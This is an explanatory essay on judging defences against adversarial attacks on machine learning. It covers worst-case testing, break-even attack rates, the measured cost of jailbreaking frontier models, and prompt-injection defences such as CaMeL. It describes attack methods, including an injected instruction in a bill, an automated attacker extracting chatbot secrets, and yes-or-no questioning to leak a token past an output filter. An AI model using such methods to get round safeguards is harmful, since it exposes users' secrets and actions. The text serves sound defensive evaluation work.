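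A worst-case result doesn't depend on guesses about who will attack. A defence that withstands the strongest attacker in a threat model also withstands every weaker one, whereas one that stops a weak attacker may fail against a stronger one. Assuming that the attacker knows the defence is also realistic for published defences, since anyone can read the paper. And one skilled attacker can share a working method with thousands of people who could never have found it themselves.

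The standard doesn't require a defence to survive unlimited computation. Trying every key would break most ciphers, and engineers accept this because no computer could try them all. But many attackers can run an attack that takes a few days of computing.

Almost every defence fails when judged by the worst attacker, so this test is little help in choosing between them. A spam filter that takes a day of GPU time per message to evade would fail, but it would still make spamming unprofitable.

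### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that most work on defending image classifiers studied games that matched no particular security concern. They proposed that anyone who studies a game as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real system it applies to. Their own attempt with voice assistants shows how hard it can be to find one. An attacker might hide a command to unlock the door inside a harmless-sounding advertisement. The disguise matters only if somebody is in the room listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken reply has little reason to disguise the command.

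In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do. Some of them had attended a seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 web pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among them looked unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a few of the other phishing pages closely and found tricks that security staff had known about for decades.

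They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with ordinary rules. The first layers block bulk attempts, including the long series of queries that many published attacks depend on. Few messages reach the deep neural network at the bottom, and the system's verdict is delayed, so a spammer gets little feedback. An experiment that attacks only the neural network and gets instant answers to thousands of queries leaves out most of what protects the site.

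*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients and normally can't query it. They also can't freely change one feature of network traffic, because the features depend on each other. On this view, defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in that field.

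The evidence has gaps, though. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and understood. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and answered their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they can still adapt. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The people in Nasr and colleagues' competition typed their attacks by hand and broke every challenge. These results are a good reason to test defences with skilled people and searches that need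 little compute, as well as with gradients, but they don't justify going back to fixed lists of attacks.

Since 2022, any attacker has also been able to rent a language model to write and revise injections, as the attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments does.

### How common do attacks have to be?

A defence can cause more mistakes than it prevents if attacks are rare, because robust image classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow calculated the break-even attack rate for a defence he had helped design.

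*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) extended adversarial training with a penalty for differences between the network's scores for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and had to make the network give a particular wrong label, the defended network classified 27.9% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. The defended network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell slightly, to 72%.

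Let q be the share of pictures that are attacks, g the accuracy gained on attacked pictures and d the accuracy lost on ordinary ones. The defence is worth having when the gain outweighs the loss:

q · g > (1 − q) · d, or equivalently q > d / (d + g)

Goodfellow put the break-even point at about 7.1% of pictures being attacks. With a gain g of 27.9 − 0.7 = 27.2 points, this implies a loss d of about 2.1 points. At 7.1%, both networks classify about 689 of every 1,000 pictures correctly. If fewer are attacks, the undefended network does better.

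The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as bad as one on an ordinary picture, g is multiplied by 100, and the defence is worthwhile once about one picture in 1,300 is attacked. The second is that the share of attacks doesn't depend on the model. Goodfellow points out that people may attack a weak model more often, which would also favour the defence.

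He also warned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, and a paper the next month showed why. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran a standard attack for up to 1,000 steps on the models that Kannan's team had released, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The defence had slowed the attack but had not stopped it. Kannan's team replied that their published results came from other models, which they had not released.

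If 0.6% is the right figure, the gain disappears and no share of attacks justifies the defence. But 27.9% may still be right if all the attackers a company meets give up after ten steps. So even a calculation meant for realistic conditions needs a strong test, because without one a company can't know how much protection it loses when attackers try harder.

The formula gives these results for Kannan and colleagues' defence and for the leading models on RobustBench, assuming that undefended networks get every attacked picture wrong in the last two rows:

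| Defended model | Loss on ordinary pictures | Gain on attacked pictures | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing on ImageNet, ten-step attack | about 2.1 points | 27.2 points | 7.1% |
| Logit pairing on ImageNet, longer attack | about 2.1 points | none | no share is enough |
| RobustBench leader, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 points | 75.3 points | 7.3% |
| RobustBench leader, ImageNet | 12.2 points | 62.1 points | 16.4% |

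The break-even share hasn't fallen as defences have improved, partly because undefended classifiers have improved too. A share of 7% would be normal for a spam filter but very unusual for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

### Measuring what an attack costs

A tester can measure the resources needed to break a defence, which is a middle ground between asking whether any attack works and asking what attackers currently do. Apruzzese and colleagues favour this approach. They argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources and that a real attacker picks the cheapest one that works. Researchers rarely take these measurements. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

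The number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's cost. In the phishing contest, the winning team used the fewest queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used nearly twice as many and submitted first. If the attacker pays for time rather than queries, the third-placed team may have had the cheaper method.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies was probably describing the same comparison that month in *State of Jailbreaks*, where the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI has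 found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

The time an attack takes depends on what the attacker wants. Davies gave 5 hours for getting help with biological weapons and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, which he took as evidence that safety comes from engineering effort rather than from smarter models.

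If expert time costs $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes costs about $17, and one that takes 7 hours costs $700. The higher price would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. If 100 people share a reusable jailbreak, it costs each of them $7. Automation can also lower the price. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds such jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, which could make hours of expert time a less useful measure.

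FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking.

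| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

A worst-case test might have reported all four models as breakable and missed a difference of more than a hundredfold. But the last two figures are only what FAR.AI spent without success, using techniques that were already public. Many single jailbreaks also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own cyberattack tests, so they are evidently much easier to find than universal ones. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. It also points out that an attacker can take a refused request to a weaker model, which limits what one company's spending can achieve when the harm doesn't depend on which model helped.

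Anthropic has treated the strength of its safeguards as a condition for release. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the resulting "costly delays".

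Waiting postpones the defender's first move. Outsiders can't study a model they can't use, while the company can keep attacking it and improving the filters. But if Anthropic were waiting for filters that no attacker could beat, it might never release the model, since AISI has found a way into every system it has tested. So the higher standard is presumably about how much effort misuse takes and how quickly the company notices it.

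### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A defender can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and arrange the rest of the system so that this does little damage. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 on this principle, to protect agents from prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file. CaMeL works roughly as follows:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the file, find the payee and the amount, make the payment.
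2. A second language model reads the file and extracts the payee and the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before any consequential step, it checks the values against a security policy, such as a rule that money may go only to payees the user has approved.

An instruction hidden in the bill to forward the last ten invoices has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the bill can't add one. Clever wording doesn't help, so the attacker gains little by moving second. An attacker could still change the account number on the bill, and then only the policy can block the attack. Ma and colleagues describe CaMeL and ROPE, which also tracks where values come from, as immune to rewording as long as their policies are correct.

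DRIFT also uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to fool that model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 3.9% to 9.0%, which is still low.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Priyal Deep and colleagues from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan gave a chatbot three secrets, including a login token, and told it to follow various security rules. A second language model then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round and learning from the replies. Most defences looked strong for the first 25 rounds. The attacker had extracted nearly everything by round 39 from a chatbot with an input filter, and by round 277 from one with security rules at both the start and end of its prompt.

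The exception was the output filter, ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. It let nothing through in the 15,000 attacks, either alone or with the other defences.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the scoring program looked for leaks in almost the same way as the filter, by matching text. The filter would therefore have blocked any reply that counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a reworded or encoded secret. An attacker might also persuade the chatbot to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the token's first character comes before M. Six such questions can identify one letter or digit, so 96 would reveal a 16-character token without any reply containing it.

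The other defences also did fairly well together. Without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret scores 0.30, so those replies revealed fragments of the instructions but no secrets. Deep and colleagues' most reliable advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt and let a separate service use them, since a chatbot can't reveal a password it has never seen.

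Restrictions of this kind require someone to specify the legitimate actions in advance, which is impossible when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, such as an online to-do list. Ma and colleagues found that in such cases Progent and DRIFT often limit the agent to reading, which stops the attacker but leaves the user's tasks undone. When the user names the action but not the details, as with the bill, the system has to trust the outside value, refuse it or ask the user. People who have to approve every payment may soon do so without looking.

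Restricting an agent's actions also doesn't help when the harm comes from text. A false hotel review can lead an agent to recommend a bad hotel without changing any step of its plan. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the defence can't rely on the user to specify a legitimate task. The harm comes from the answer, and no list of forbidden strings covers every way to explain how to make a weapon.
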